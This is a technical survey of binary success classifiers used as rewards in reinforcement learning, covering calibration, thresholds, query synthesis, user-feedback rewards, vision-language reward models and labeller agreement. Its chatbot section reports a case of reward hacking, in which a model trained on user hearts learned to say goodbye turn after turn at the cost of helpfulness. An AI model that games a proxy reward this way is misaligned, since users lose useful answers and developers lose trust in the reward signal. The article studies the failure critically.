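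The classifier's output can also supplement an existing reward, as in the Atari experiments of the previous section. RLinf computes a weighted sum of the two, though its simulation examples give the environment's own reward a weight of 0. Any bonus for being in a good state can make the robot linger there again. A known fix is to reward changes in the score, with a bonus of $\gamma p(s') - p(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The robot then gains about 0.3 on reaching the hovering state and slowly loses all of it by staying there. Provided the score counts as 0 once the attempt is over, these bonuses add up to the same total whatever the robot does, so they can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason to improve the success classifier instead of adding a bonus.

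### Rebalanced data and inflated probabilities

When a robot has just begun to learn, only one frame in a thousand might show the task completed. A classifier trained on these frames could reach 99.9% accuracy by labeling every frame bad, so developers usually repeat good frames or drop bad ones. *WoVR+* (2026), a system that trains robots inside a learned simulator, samples good and bad frames equally often. RLinf drops bad frames until two or three remain for each good one.

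This helps the network learn what success looks like, but it inflates the probabilities. The odds that a state is good, $p/(1-p)$, are the product of two factors: how much more typical the picture is of good states than of bad ones, and the odds of meeting a good state at all. Rebalancing changes only the second factor. If the true share of good states is $\pi$ and their share of the training data is $\pi_{\text{train}}$, then the odds in the network's output are too high by a factor of

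$$k = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}{\pi/(1-\pi)} .$$

Suppose that 0.1% of states are good and the developer raises their share of the training data to 10%. The true odds that a state is good are 1 to 999 and the training odds are 1 to 9, so the training odds are $k = 111$ times too high. An output of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1 in the training data but 1 to 111 in reality, a probability of about 0.9%. An output of 0.85 corresponds to a true probability of only 4.9%. A state would need an output above 0.99 to be as likely good as bad.

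If $\pi$ is known, the correction is to subtract $\ln k$, here about 4.7, from the raw output $f(s)$. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for probabilities and explains that it is exact only if resampling preserves the distribution of examples within each class, as dropping bad examples at random does. The formula failed to repair the calibration after SMOTE, a popular method that changes this distribution by blending existing examples into new ones.

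Robot data also break this condition because operators collect near misses on purpose, so the bad states in the training set are much harder to classify than the typical bad state in practice. The share of good states also changes as the policy learns, so no single correction is right throughout training. HIL-SERL's usual mix of one good state to five bad ones would inflate the odds of a good state about 200 times for an early policy that succeeds in one frame per thousand. Once the robot can insert a memory card in 4.8 seconds, and the attempt ends there, about one frame in 48 is good and the factor falls to about 9.

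Another option is to fit a correction curve to labelled states that the network was not trained on. The most common version, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, 2024) shows that Platt scaling is appropriate after undersampling only if it would also have calibrated a model trained on the complete data, and recommends a more flexible curve otherwise. The states used to fit the curve would still need to include good and bad cases in realistic proportions.

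How much the correction matters depends on the reward formula. It never changes the network's ranking of states, so with a thresholded reward it has the same effect as moving the threshold. With the log-odds formula, leaving a factor of 111 uncorrected adds 4.7 to the reward at every step, enough to turn a penalty for lingering into a bonus.

*Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) notes that practitioners sometimes keep the inflation deliberately, because missing a case of the rare class is worse than a false alarm. That makes sense in a test for a rare disease. In a reward classifier, however, the rare class is success, and a false success is usually worse than a missed one, so the inflation makes the worse mistake more likely.

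### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold removes some false positives and adds some false negatives. If a false positive costs $c_{FP}$, a false negative costs $c_{FN}$ and the probabilities are calibrated, the total expected cost is lowest when the reward goes only to states with

$$p(s) > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}} .$$

A threshold of 0.5, the default in Hugging Face's robotics software LeRobot, is right if false positives and false negatives are equally bad. The 0.85 used by Johannsmeier and Narang would be right if a false positive were about 5.7 times as bad as a false negative, and the 0.95 used by Zhang and colleagues if it were 19 times as bad. None of them derives the threshold this way, and rebalancing the training data would make these ratios wrong. Still, developers clearly regard false positives as worse. RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)* sets 0.8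 for a physical arm, whereas the simulation example uses 0.5. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model asked for a yes or no was too optimistic about robot attempts, and that accepting a "yes" only when its probability was above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives.

False positives do more harm than false negatives, largely because of how the learning algorithm works. HIL-SERL trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that follows each action. When the classifier labels a state as a success, the attempt ends and the critic's target for the last action is exactly 1. If the label was wrong, the robot never observes what would have happened next, and later updates spread the error to the actions that led there, giving them estimated returns of 0.97, 0.94 and so on. After a false negative, the attempt continues. The cup is still on the shelf a tenth of a second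 later, and the classifier may label it correctly then.

A false positive can also occur at any step of an attempt. If each bad frame had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, 63% of unsuccessful 100-step attempts would end in an undeserved reward. Zhang and colleagues require the score to stay above 0.95 for two frames in a row, which would cut the figure in this example to about 1%. The real reduction is smaller because a misleading view of the cup usually lasts longer than a tenth of a second, so errors are not independent. *WoVR+* instead keeps giving the reward once the classifier has detected success. This prevents fluctuating scores from interrupting the reward after a real success, but it also makes a single false positive permanent.

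Experiments mostly support the view that false positives do more damage than false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) started from a correct reward and flipped some of its values at random. False positives hurt learning much more, because an agent that misses the reward in some goal states can still learn from the others. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports that in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with a reward model prone to false positives did worse than agents with no such model. Having no model is equivalent to having one that misses every success.

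Recent results for language agents are less clear-cut. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) corrected the rewards of agents that practised in a simulated environment. The agents reached 45.0% without corrections, 52.5% with false failures corrected, and 60.5% with false successes corrected. But false successes were 2.9 to 10.9 times as frequent as false failures, so part of the gain comes from fixing more errors, and a single false success may not have been more harmful than a single false failure. Correcting both kinds gave only 55.0%, which suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance.

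False negatives do little harm only when they are scattered across different situations. If the classifier never recognises a blue cup, a robot practising with one gets no reward to learn from. Raising the threshold removes only false positives in which the classifier has low confidence, and no threshold below the maximum score can filter out a false positive that receives that score. *Robometer* reports that an earlier general-purpose reward model often gave its maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. *CriticHack* (2026) found that training against such models made robots succeed more often, but also fail with the wrong object more often.

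### The recipe in SERL and HIL-SERL

In HIL-SERL's *Training on Franka Arm Walkthrough*, labelling works as in the NVIDIA system, with the space bar as the button. The bad examples include half-inserted memory cards, as well as cards in various places around the workspace, right next to the slot and pushed against the wrong part of the motherboard. The walkthrough recommends two to three times as many bad examples as good ones, to prevent false positives. It also suggests an extra camera for the classifier, or a closer crop of the same picture, if success is hard to see.

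About a thousand pictures are far too few to train a large image network from scratch, so Luo and colleagues process the camera images with ResNet-10, a small network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. The NVIDIA classifiers build on the same kind of network.

The demonstrations that follow also test the new classifier, because it decides when each one has succeeded. If an attempt ends while the card is still in the air, the operator records more examples of a card in the air, labeled bad, and retrains the classifier. The instructions allow changing the threshold but strongly recommend collecting more data first. This is sound advice because new examples can correct a specific mistake, while a higher threshold makes real successes harder to detect everywhere.

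When the arm starts practising, the operator takes over often enough that a third or more of the early attempts earn the reward, then takes over less as the policy improves. In grasping tasks, a small penalty for each gripper action discourages needless opening and closing.

In SERL, the robot learned to route a cable through a clip in 31 minutes and to move an object between two bins in 105 minutes, and it succeeded in all 100 test trials of each task. For the bins, one policy moved the object across and another moved it back, each with its own reward, so nobody had to reset the scene. A third task, inserting a component into a circuit board, also reached 100 out of 100, but its reward came from the arm's position, so that result isn't evidence about classifiers. HIL-SERL added the human corrections and tackled harder tasks. Its lead over imitation was widest on the timing belt task, which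 took six hours of practice and where imitation succeeded only 2% of the time.

The classifiers behind several of these policies were 95% to 97% accurate, which seems too low. If the memory card classifier's 3% error rate had consisted of false positives scattered over ordinary practice, about 95% of unsuccessful 100-step attempts would have ended in an undeserved reward, and the robot could hardly have learned the task. The errors during practice must have been rarer or mostly missed successes. One likely reason is that the labelled data contained many deliberate near misses, which are harder to classify than most of what the robot sees. A reward classifier's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate and a description of the states used to measure it.

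SERL also offers an option called VICE, which keeps retraining the classifier with states the policy visits as bad examples, but HIL-SERL and most of its successors freeze the classifier before practice begins. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues instead retrained theirs during practice. Whenever the operator confirms a success, that frame becomes a good example. All other frames provisionally count as bad, including those the classifier scored as successes, so its false positives never become good examples. A retrained version replaces the old one only if its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on good and on bad frames, exceeds 92% on held-out frames.

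They tested this on a robot that pushes a piece of candy while the scene changes twice. The frozen classifier's balanced accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, while the retrained one finished at about 96%. The comparison favors the retrained classifier because the test frames included its own training data and the labels were the operator's confirmations, which can miss real successes. These flaws don't explain the frozen classifier's drop as easily.

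## How a limited number of judgments is made to cover many states

About a thousand labelled pictures are enough for a memory card classifier because the card, the slot and the cameras barely change between attempts. Most agents encounter more varied states. A car reaches bends it has never driven, and a chatbot almost never has the same conversation twice. Labelling more states at random covers this variety slowly, because most new labels go to ordinary states that the classifier already gets right. Developers have therefore tried to pick more useful states, collect labels that people give anyway, start from models that already connect pictures with words, and replace the human labeller with a model.

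### Inventing states to ask about

When people label only the states an agent has visited, the classifier must extrapolate to the rest. If a delivery robot practises only on the ground floor, for example, nobody labels the top of the stairs. To fill this gap, ReQueST, the method of Reddy and colleagues, generates imaginary situations and asks people to label them.

The developer first records the agent moving around, without labels, and trains a model on the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. ReQueST uses this model as a simulator to generate short imaginary trajectories. A person labels every step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward classifier trains on these labels. The cycle then repeats with new trajectories.

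The ideal question would be the one whose answer most improves the final agent. Nobody can compute this, since it would mean training a new agent for every possible answer to every possible question. ReQueST instead uses four simpler objectives and generates a trajectory for each:

- **Highest uncertainty.** Several classifiers train on the same labels from different random starting points, and ReQueST looks for states on which they disagree.
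- **Highest predicted reward.** If a state that the classifier scores very highly is really bad, the person's label exposes the false positive before an agent can exploit it.
- **Lowest predicted reward.** This adds unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary practice.
- **Greatest novelty.** ReQueST looks for states far from everything labelled so far, whatever their predicted reward.

Classifiers can give a state an average score of 0.5 without disagreeing. If four classifiers all score it 0.5, they all treat it as ambiguous, and another label will probably improve them little. If two score it 0.9 and two score it 0.1, a label can show which pair is right. ReQueST measures disagreement by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between each classifier's prediction and their average prediction. With two classes, this is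 0 in the first case and about 0.37 in the second.

An unrestricted search for extreme values tends to end in meaningless pictures. For each objective $J$, ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the simulator gives to the trajectory. A large $\lambda$ keeps the questions realistic and a small one lets them stray further from practice.

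A simple navigation task shows the benefit most clearly. The agent practises in a square, starting in the lower left corner with the goal nearby. A trap lies towards the upper right, where the agent almost never goes while practising. In the test, the agent starts in the upper right corner and must get past the trap. After training on a few demonstrations, the classifier wrongly extrapolated that going up and to the right was good even beyond the goal, so the first reward-maximising questions were about the far corner. Labelling those states "neutral" corrected the mistake. Later questions about uncertain states were mostly about the edges of the goal and the trap, where labels show exactly how large each is.

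ReQueST's classifier learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, in which people labelled only states visited in practice, did not learn to recognise any unsafe states. Their agents fell into the trap in 75% of attempts and never reached the goal.

Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that agents wouldn't encounter the trap during practice. When they tested the agents from the same starting point used in practice, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods, or worse. Invented states are therefore worth labelling when the agent will later go somewhere it didn't reach in practice. The labels also came from a program that knew the true reward, but a person might have found some of the invented states hard to judge. In Car Racing, the most realistic setting worked best, and asking for unsafe states helped more than any other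 objective.

### The same method with human labellers

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, tried ReQueST with people in a more complicated world. The agent sees a three-dimensional arena from its own point of view and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors first explored the arena for a total of 160 hours and produced 15,000 recordings for the simulator. The reward model then took another 10 hours of human work.

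Those 10 hours produced *reward sketches* rather than binary labels. A contractor watches a 50-frame clip and draws a curve with the mouse, giving each moment a value between −1 and 1. The curve rises as the agent approaches an apple and turns negative near the edge. The first 500 sketches covered random imaginary trajectories, and another 200 covered trajectories that the reward model scored especially high or low.

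The agent ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent moving at random ate one. A standard reinforcement learning agent with the true reward ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning to avoid it. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and most of those were contractors' mistakes while exploring.

Performance levelled off after roughly 250 sketches. These contain around 9,000 separate values, so the result does not show that 250 labels are enough. The simulator seems to have taken most of the effort. The sketches took only about 6% of the human time, and more of them would not have helped.

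Rahtz and colleagues also tried the three labels of the original method, using "good" only for the moment of eating an apple. The resulting agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Only about ten of the 500 random trajectories included eating an apple, so the reward model had about ten good examples, however many labels the contractors gave. A sketch, by contrast, records progress in every clip that shows an apple.

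This is a weakness of labels that mean "the goal is achieved now", but the comparison changed two things at once. The sketches offered more values to choose from, and they rewarded being near an apple instead of eating it. A yes-or-no label for "close to an apple" might have closed much of the gap, but like the sketches, it would have given the agent a reason to stand beside an apple forever. To prevent this with the sketches, Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and soon afterwards fell to 0.1 or less, which usually meant that the apple had disappeared because the agent had eaten it.

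Robot operators solve the shortage of good examples more directly, by steering the arm to success and recording the result. ReQueST's questions are more useful for finding bad states that nobody thought to demonstrate. However, ReQueST can only find states that its simulator can generate, and the simulator is unlikely to generate a blue cup if the recordings contain nothing like one.

### Collecting labels from users

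A company with a popular chatbot can get labels from its users without hiring labelers. In the system Han and colleagues built at Meta, the state is a conversation of up to ten turns that ends in the chatbot's reply, and the label is 1 if the user left a heart on that reply. They chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week.

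Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so collecting 100,000 hearts takes around 100 million replies, and the labels are free only to a company that already has an enormous number of users. Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts to 10% in their training set of a million examples, which inflated the odds 111-fold, as in the earlier example of rebalancing. As a result, the existing chatbot's replies got an average score of 0.022, about 22 times the real rate. The scores were useful for ranking replies but were not the probability of a heart in real use.

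Han and colleagues first checked whether the model could predict how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. They used the model to score ten past versions' replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the versions' average scores and the changes in hearts during live tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.8 and 0.99, but even 0.8 would be useful for deciding which version to release. But none of the ten had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the result is weak evidence about how well the model would predict reactions to a chatbot that had been.

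They then trained two such versions and compared them with an otherwise identical chatbot whose reward ignored hearts. In live tests with at least a million prompts each, the version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them, and the one with a larger weight received 28% more, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The model had predicted rises of about 18% and 33%, both within the margin of error, so it still predicted hearts fairly well after training.

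The chatbots' average helpfulness score, from a separate reward model, fell by about 4% and 16%. Replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% and 2.8%, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the larger weight, which signed off with "Sending Love!", sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, and even the version with the smaller weight could answer a greeting with a farewell. This reward hacking arose because people often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average reply to have one.

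### Why a missing heart is not a verdict of "bad"

A user who leaves no heart may have disliked the reply. Far more often, the user was satisfied and read on, had never noticed the feature, or doesn't send hearts to software. The training set nevertheless records all of these as 0. If we assume that nobody leaves a heart on a bad reply, the model learns the product of two probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{heart} \mid s) = \Pr(\text{good} \mid s) \times \Pr(\text{heart} \mid \text{good}, s) .$$

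The model would still rank replies correctly if the second factor, the fraction of good replies that users leave hearts on, were constant, but it varies a great deal. Suppose a factual answer has a 90% chance of being good and a warm farewell has a 50% chance, but users leave a heart on one in 2,000 good factual answers and one in 250 good farewells. The answer's chance of a heart is then 0.045% and the farewell's is 0.2%, so the model scores the farewell more than four times as high even though it is less likely to be good.

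Han and colleagues observed such effects. Their model was poor at telling factual from non-factual replies, and it sometimes penalised correct refusals, because people seldom send a heart after a refusal. Filtering out some of the unsafe examples barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward. Collecting more hearts would not fix the problem either, since a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same product.

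A third experiment by Han and colleagues shows that the labels being binary isn't the main problem. They used a public dataset in which people had compared two replies to the same prompt. They trained one reward model on the pairs and another on a single reply from each pair, labelled 1 if the person had preferred it and 0 otherwise. The second model was only 3% less accurate at predicting which of two replies people would prefer, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples.

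This is a good result for binary labels, especially since the labels were cruder than they needed to be, with the better of two poor replies still counted as a 1. But every 0 came from a person who had read the reply and preferred another. The experiment shows that binary data can nearly match paired data when both contain real judgments. It did not test whether a lack of feedback can be counted as a judgment.

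### Starting from a model that already connects pictures and words

A small image network needs examples of every new task because its labels don't describe the task. A vision-language model can take an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" as input and compare it with a video, so labels for one task can help with others. Three systems from 2026 use this in different ways.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) further trained existing vision-language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 45,000 robot videos. The models score each attempt from 1, for no success, to 5, for perfect completion. On instructions absent from training, the larger model was off by 0.67 points on average, the lowest error among 22 models, including much bigger general-purpose ones. Its error varied widely, however, and was about 1.4 points on videos from one two-armed robot.

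Lee and colleagues chose five scores instead of two based on a test in simulation. They trained models to predict either success or degrees of progress, and used each as the reward for three tasks. Robots rewarded for predicted progress learned nearly as well as robots that received the true reward, while robots rewarded for predicted success did significantly worse. The true reward in this test was also binary, so two classes can be enough. Predicted success probably worked less well because a mistake about success turns the worst reward into the best one, whereas a mistake about progress usually changes the reward by a point or two.

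*Robometer* instead trains a 4-billion-parameter model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, and the model scores every frame. In a successful demonstration, the training target for progress rises steadily from 0 to 1, and only the last frame counts as a success. A state is therefore treated as good if it looks like the point where someone stopped recording. Operators sometimes kept recording after the task was done, so the developers checked ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended.

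Failed attempts have no such target, because nobody has recorded how far each one got. *Robometer* learns from them by comparison, since a successful attempt at a task must be better than a failed one. It also creates failures by playing part of a successful video backwards, so the cup leaves the shelf again, or by pairing a video with the instruction for another task. Adding failed attempts more than doubled its ability to rank failed, partial and successful attempts, compared with training on progress alone.

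The third system, *TOPReward*, uses an existing model without training it further. It shows the model the video and a sentence stating that the robot completes the task, then asks whether the sentence is true. The score is the log probability of the answer "True". Asking openly available models for a percentage worked much worse, apparently because they are bad at producing numbers and not because they misread the video. To decide whether an attempt succeeded, *TOPReward* combines how much the lead of "True" over "False" grew between the start and end of the video with how far "Yes" leads "No" when the model judges the whole video.

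*TOPReward* reports a higher ROC-AUC than *Robometer* on the 279 attempts described earlier (0.939 against 0.930), even with a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. *Robometer* reports a much larger gap in its own favor on its own set of 976 recordings. The agreement between a model's scores and the true order of those attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.64 for *Robometer* and 0.13 for *TOPReward*.

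Each system outperforms the other on its own developers' data, by a clear or narrow margin, so neither result settles which is better. The reversal may come partly from the method tested, because *Robometer*'s developers used the plain "True" score without the second question. *TOPReward* can also lose much of its accuracy if the software wraps the question in the usual chat markers. To find out which system suits a particular robot, a developer still needs labelled attempts by that robot.

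Tests on real robots are more informative because they show what a policy learns from the scores. With *Robometer* as the reward, a robot's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, the rate rose from 20% to 70% with *Robometer* and did not improve with RoboReward. *CriticHack* tested whether both models gave full marks for picking up the wrong object, and only RoboReward did so often. In a separate comparison on 100 attempts, *Robometer* was also better at detecting failures, with an average F1 score of 0.81 against 0.74 (a perfect detector scores 1).

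These methods are still limited by what a camera can show. *Robometer* cannot measure how firmly a gripper holds a cup, so it cannot distinguish a weak grip from a good one until the cup slips. *TOPReward* can be less reliable with small objects and precise alignment, so it may misjudge a memory card that is one millimetre short of its slot.

### Letting a model do the labelling

Most public robot videos show successes, since people record them to teach robots what to do. Lee and colleagues had a model turn these successes into failures by changing the instruction but not the video. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot deserves full marks if that was the instruction, the lowest score if the instruction was "clean the pot", and partial credit if it was to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot did at least move the pepper. They also cut successful videos short, so that the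 robot appears to stop halfway.

According to *Better Reward Models for Robots*, a DeepLearning.AI article, GPT-5 mini described each video and a smaller language model proposed new instructions. GPT-5 mini then assigned scores and discarded examples whose labels did not fit. Running these steps for every video would be too slow while a robot practices, so Lee and colleagues ran them once and trained their faster models on the results.

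The trained 8-billion-parameter model then scored attempts slightly more accurately than GPT-5 mini did when asked directly, with an average error of 0.67 points against 0.69. A model can match or beat its labeller if the labeller labels the training data more carefully than it can score attempts during use, and if other labellers contribute. The training data here also included human scores from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials.

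Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's average error on the whole test rose from 0.85 to 1.45. Lee and colleagues conclude that such failures are necessary for a general-purpose model, but much of the test consists of failures made in the same way, which weakens the evidence. On the RoboArena part, where robots failed naturally and people graded them, the model did just as well without the artificial failures (0.80 against 0.81). The artificial failures clearly teach a model to notice when an instruction doesn't match a video, but it is less certain that they teach it to recognise a real robot's mistakes.

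People checked every example in the test set, and Lee and colleagues removed those that failed. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes cases where the labelling model and the person disagreed. Accuracy on this test can therefore be higher than accuracy on all videos, as can also happen when a developer drops the states that labellers were unsure about. The share of examples that people rejected would more directly measure how often the labelling model was wrong. Having some people label videos without first seeing the model's score would also help, since it is easy to agree with a score that looks reasonable.

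The most practical test is to replace the human judge during a robot's training. Lee and colleagues trained a robot arm on two tasks, with a person, RoboReward or Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 judging each attempt:

| Judge during training | Success at moving a toy onto a towel | Success at opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
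| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Using RoboReward as the judge produced most of the successes that using a person did. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so RoboReward fell short by five successes on one task and two on the other, which could be partly due to chance. The Gemini model's low scores show that results depend heavily on the choice of judge, and a developer can only find out whether a judge is good enough by comparing it with people.

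Human judgment also enters these systems before any training starts. People wrote the five-point scale that GPT-5 mini applied, including the rule that an attempt missing "a single minor requirement" gets a 4. *TOPReward* needs no labels for training, but it used them in its design to choose the word "True", which separated successful from failed attempts most clearly. Someone also has to pick a threshold to turn any of these scores into a reward of 0 or 1, which requires labelled attempts from both sides of it.

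### What each approach costs, and who decides what is good

| Approach | Human work | Other costs | Who decides what is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about invented states | 10 hours of sketches and 160 hours of exploring in the 3D arena | A simulator learned for each environment | The person who answers the questions |
| Collecting users' reactions | None beyond ordinary use | About 100 million replies for 100,000 hearts | The users who choose to react |
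| Training a vision-language model further | Demonstrations and grades, mostly made for other purposes | One large training run, shared by many tasks | The people who recorded and graded the attempts |
| Asking an existing vision-language model | Labelled attempts to check it and set a threshold | Running a large model several times per attempt | Whoever writes the instruction, as the model interprets it |
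| Letting a model label | Writing the scale and checking a sample | Several model calls per training example | Whoever writes the scale, as the labelling model applies it |

For a single fixed task, using a general-purpose model is not obviously less work than labelling states directly. An operator can label 1,200 frames of a memory card in five minutes, and the resulting classifier reflects that operator's own definition of success. General-purpose models save work when a robot has to learn dozens of tasks, or when nobody knows in advance what the next instruction will be.

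Methods that save labelling effort usually give the developer less control over what "good" means. A person labelling invented states can decide that a cup at the edge of the shelf counts as bad. Users who leave hearts have never agreed on what a heart means, and the company cannot instruct them. With a pretrained model, the developer can write "well away from the edge" into the instruction, but has to check whether the scores reflect it.

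A developer could also combine these approaches by having a vision-language model score every state, then spending an hour of human time labeling the states it scores highest, as ReQueST's second objective suggests. A policy will seek out those states, so false positives do the most damage there. These labels would give a poor estimate of the overall error rate because the states were chosen to expose mistakes, so the developer would need a separate random sample for that.

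## How the quality of the labels is assessed

A random sample of labelled states shows how often the reward model agrees with the labels, but the labels can be wrong. A labeller might press the wrong key, misunderstand the task, disagree with colleagues about what counts as good, or see an image that doesn't show the relevant detail, such as whether a cup is touching a shelf. The reward model learns something different in each case, and no single check reveals all four problems.

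| Problem | Example | What the classifier learns | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | The operator presses the wrong key | Roughly the right boundary, with less confidence | The same person labels the same states again |
| Systematic label error | Every labeller counts a half-inserted memory card as inserted | The mistake | An expert reviews a sample |
| Real disagreement | Some labellers accept a cup at the edge of the shelf and others don't | The share of labellers who accept it | Several people label the same states |
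| Hidden features | The gripper blocks the view of the cup | What success looks like from that camera | A second sensor or a later outcome |

Slips usually do the least harm. If labellers flip 10% of labels at random, a good state still gets the right label nine times out of ten, so with enough data the classifier puts it on the right side of 0.5. However, the classifier's probabilities shrink towards the middle. If it is well calibrated to these labels, it never outputs more than 0.9, so no state would earn a reward under the 0.95 threshold that Zhang and colleagues used.

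Developers can also design the reward model to allow for labelers' mistakes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare short clips and assumed that the contractors answered at random 10% of the time. This amounts to a 5% error rate, since half of the random answers would be right by luck. On most of the Atari games tested, people's answers were about as useful as the same number from a program that knew the true score, or slightly less useful. The program could often match people's results with 40% fewer answers, so the effect of human inconsistency was mostly that more labels were needed. The exception was Q\*bert, where the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

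More labels don't correct a systematic error. An operator who holds down a button during success, as in the NVIDIA system, will probably press it slightly late. At ten frames a second, a delay of 0.2 seconds mislabels the first two good frames of every success as "bad", and the classifier learns that success begins later than it does. This does little harm, but counting half-inserted cards as inserted could ruin the policy. Having the same person label the frames again reveals neither error, because they are likely to repeat it.

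When labellers disagree about what counts as good, the classifier learns an average of their views. If seven labellers in ten accept a cup at the edge of the shelf, a calibrated classifier scores it 0.7, and a reward threshold of 0.85 rejects it even though most labellers accept it. More labels would only make the estimate of that 70% more precise. Somebody has to decide whether a cup at the edge counts as good and write the decision into the labelling guide.

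Having each labeller label some states twice helps to separate slips from disagreement between labellers. A labeller who slips on a share $e$ of states, independently each time, will contradict their own earlier label on a share $2e(1-e)$, which is 9.5% when $e$ is 5%. If two labellers each contradict themselves on 2% of states but contradict each other on 15%, slips account for only about 2 of those 15 percentage points, so the rest must come from different standards or knowledge. The second round should take place some days later and show the states in a new order, because people remember their answers.

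### Agreement when bad states are rare

Suppose two labellers, A and B, judge the same 100 states, and both think that few of them are bad:

| | B says good | B says bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says good | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| A says bad | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Labelers A and B agree on 92% of the states, but this alone doesn't show that their labels are reliable, because someone who pressed "good" every time without looking would agree with A on 94%.

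*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement expected if both labellers gave out their verdicts at random in the same proportions as before:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} .$$

Here $p_e = 0.94 \times 0.94 + 0.06 \times 0.06 \approx 0.887$, so kappa is $(0.92 - 0.887)/(1 - 0.887) \approx 0.29$. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the person who always pressed "good" would get 0.

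Kappa was even lower in a real case from veterinary medicine. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who judged whether eye abnormalities should rule dogs out of breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18. They agreed on excluding one dog and disagreed about seven others. The same vet was stricter in six of those seven cases, which suggests different standards more than random slips, though seven cases are too few to be sure.

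Kappa also has a weakness when one class is rare. Kowalska and colleagues kept the number of agreements at 53 but changed the data so that the two verdicts were about equally common, and kappa rose to 0.77. According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, critics object that kappa gives labellers no credit for recognising that most cases belong to one class. A developer therefore shouldn't compare kappas from datasets with different shares of bad states, or rely on a fixed cut-off for "good" agreement.

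Agreement is more informative when reported separately for each class. For bad states, it is twice the number of states that both labellers call bad, divided by the total number of "bad" labels the two give. In the example it is $4/12$, or 33%, compared with 96% for good states. The vets' figures were 22% for exclusions and 94% for approvals. The separate figures show that the labellers rarely agree on which states are bad.

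None of these measures detects a mistake that the labellers share. If the same camera angle misleads two labellers in the same way, they agree perfectly, so their kappa is 1.

### Combining several labels

The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote. If three labellers each independently mislabel 5% of states, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time, and with five labellers this falls to about 0.1%. But voting increases the error rate on states that most labellers get wrong. If each labeller independently mislabels a certain kind of state 70% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 78% of the time.

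A majority vote also gives a careless labeller as much weight as a careful one. The statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a model in 1979 that estimates each labeller's reliability from the labels alone. It gives every labeller two error rates, one for good states and one for bad. If $\pi$ is the share of good states and $y_j$ is labeller $j$'s verdict, the odds that a state is good are

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid y)}{P(\text{bad} \mid y)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \prod_j \frac{P(y_j \mid \text{good})}{P(y_j \mid \text{bad})} .$$

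Nobody knows the labellers' error rates or the states' true classes at the start, so the algorithm estimates each in turn. It first treats the majority label for each state as true and counts how often each labeller disagrees with it. It then uses these error rates to compute the probability that each state is good, uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats until the estimates converge.

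Suppose the algorithm finds that A is right 95% of the time, that B and C are each right only 60% of the time, and that half the states are good. If A calls a state bad and B and C call it good, the odds that it is good are $(0.05/0.95) \times (0.6/0.4)^2 \approx 0.12$, a probability of about 11%, so A's label outweighs the other two. The developer can preserve the remaining uncertainty by training the classifier on the 11% instead of rounding it to 0.

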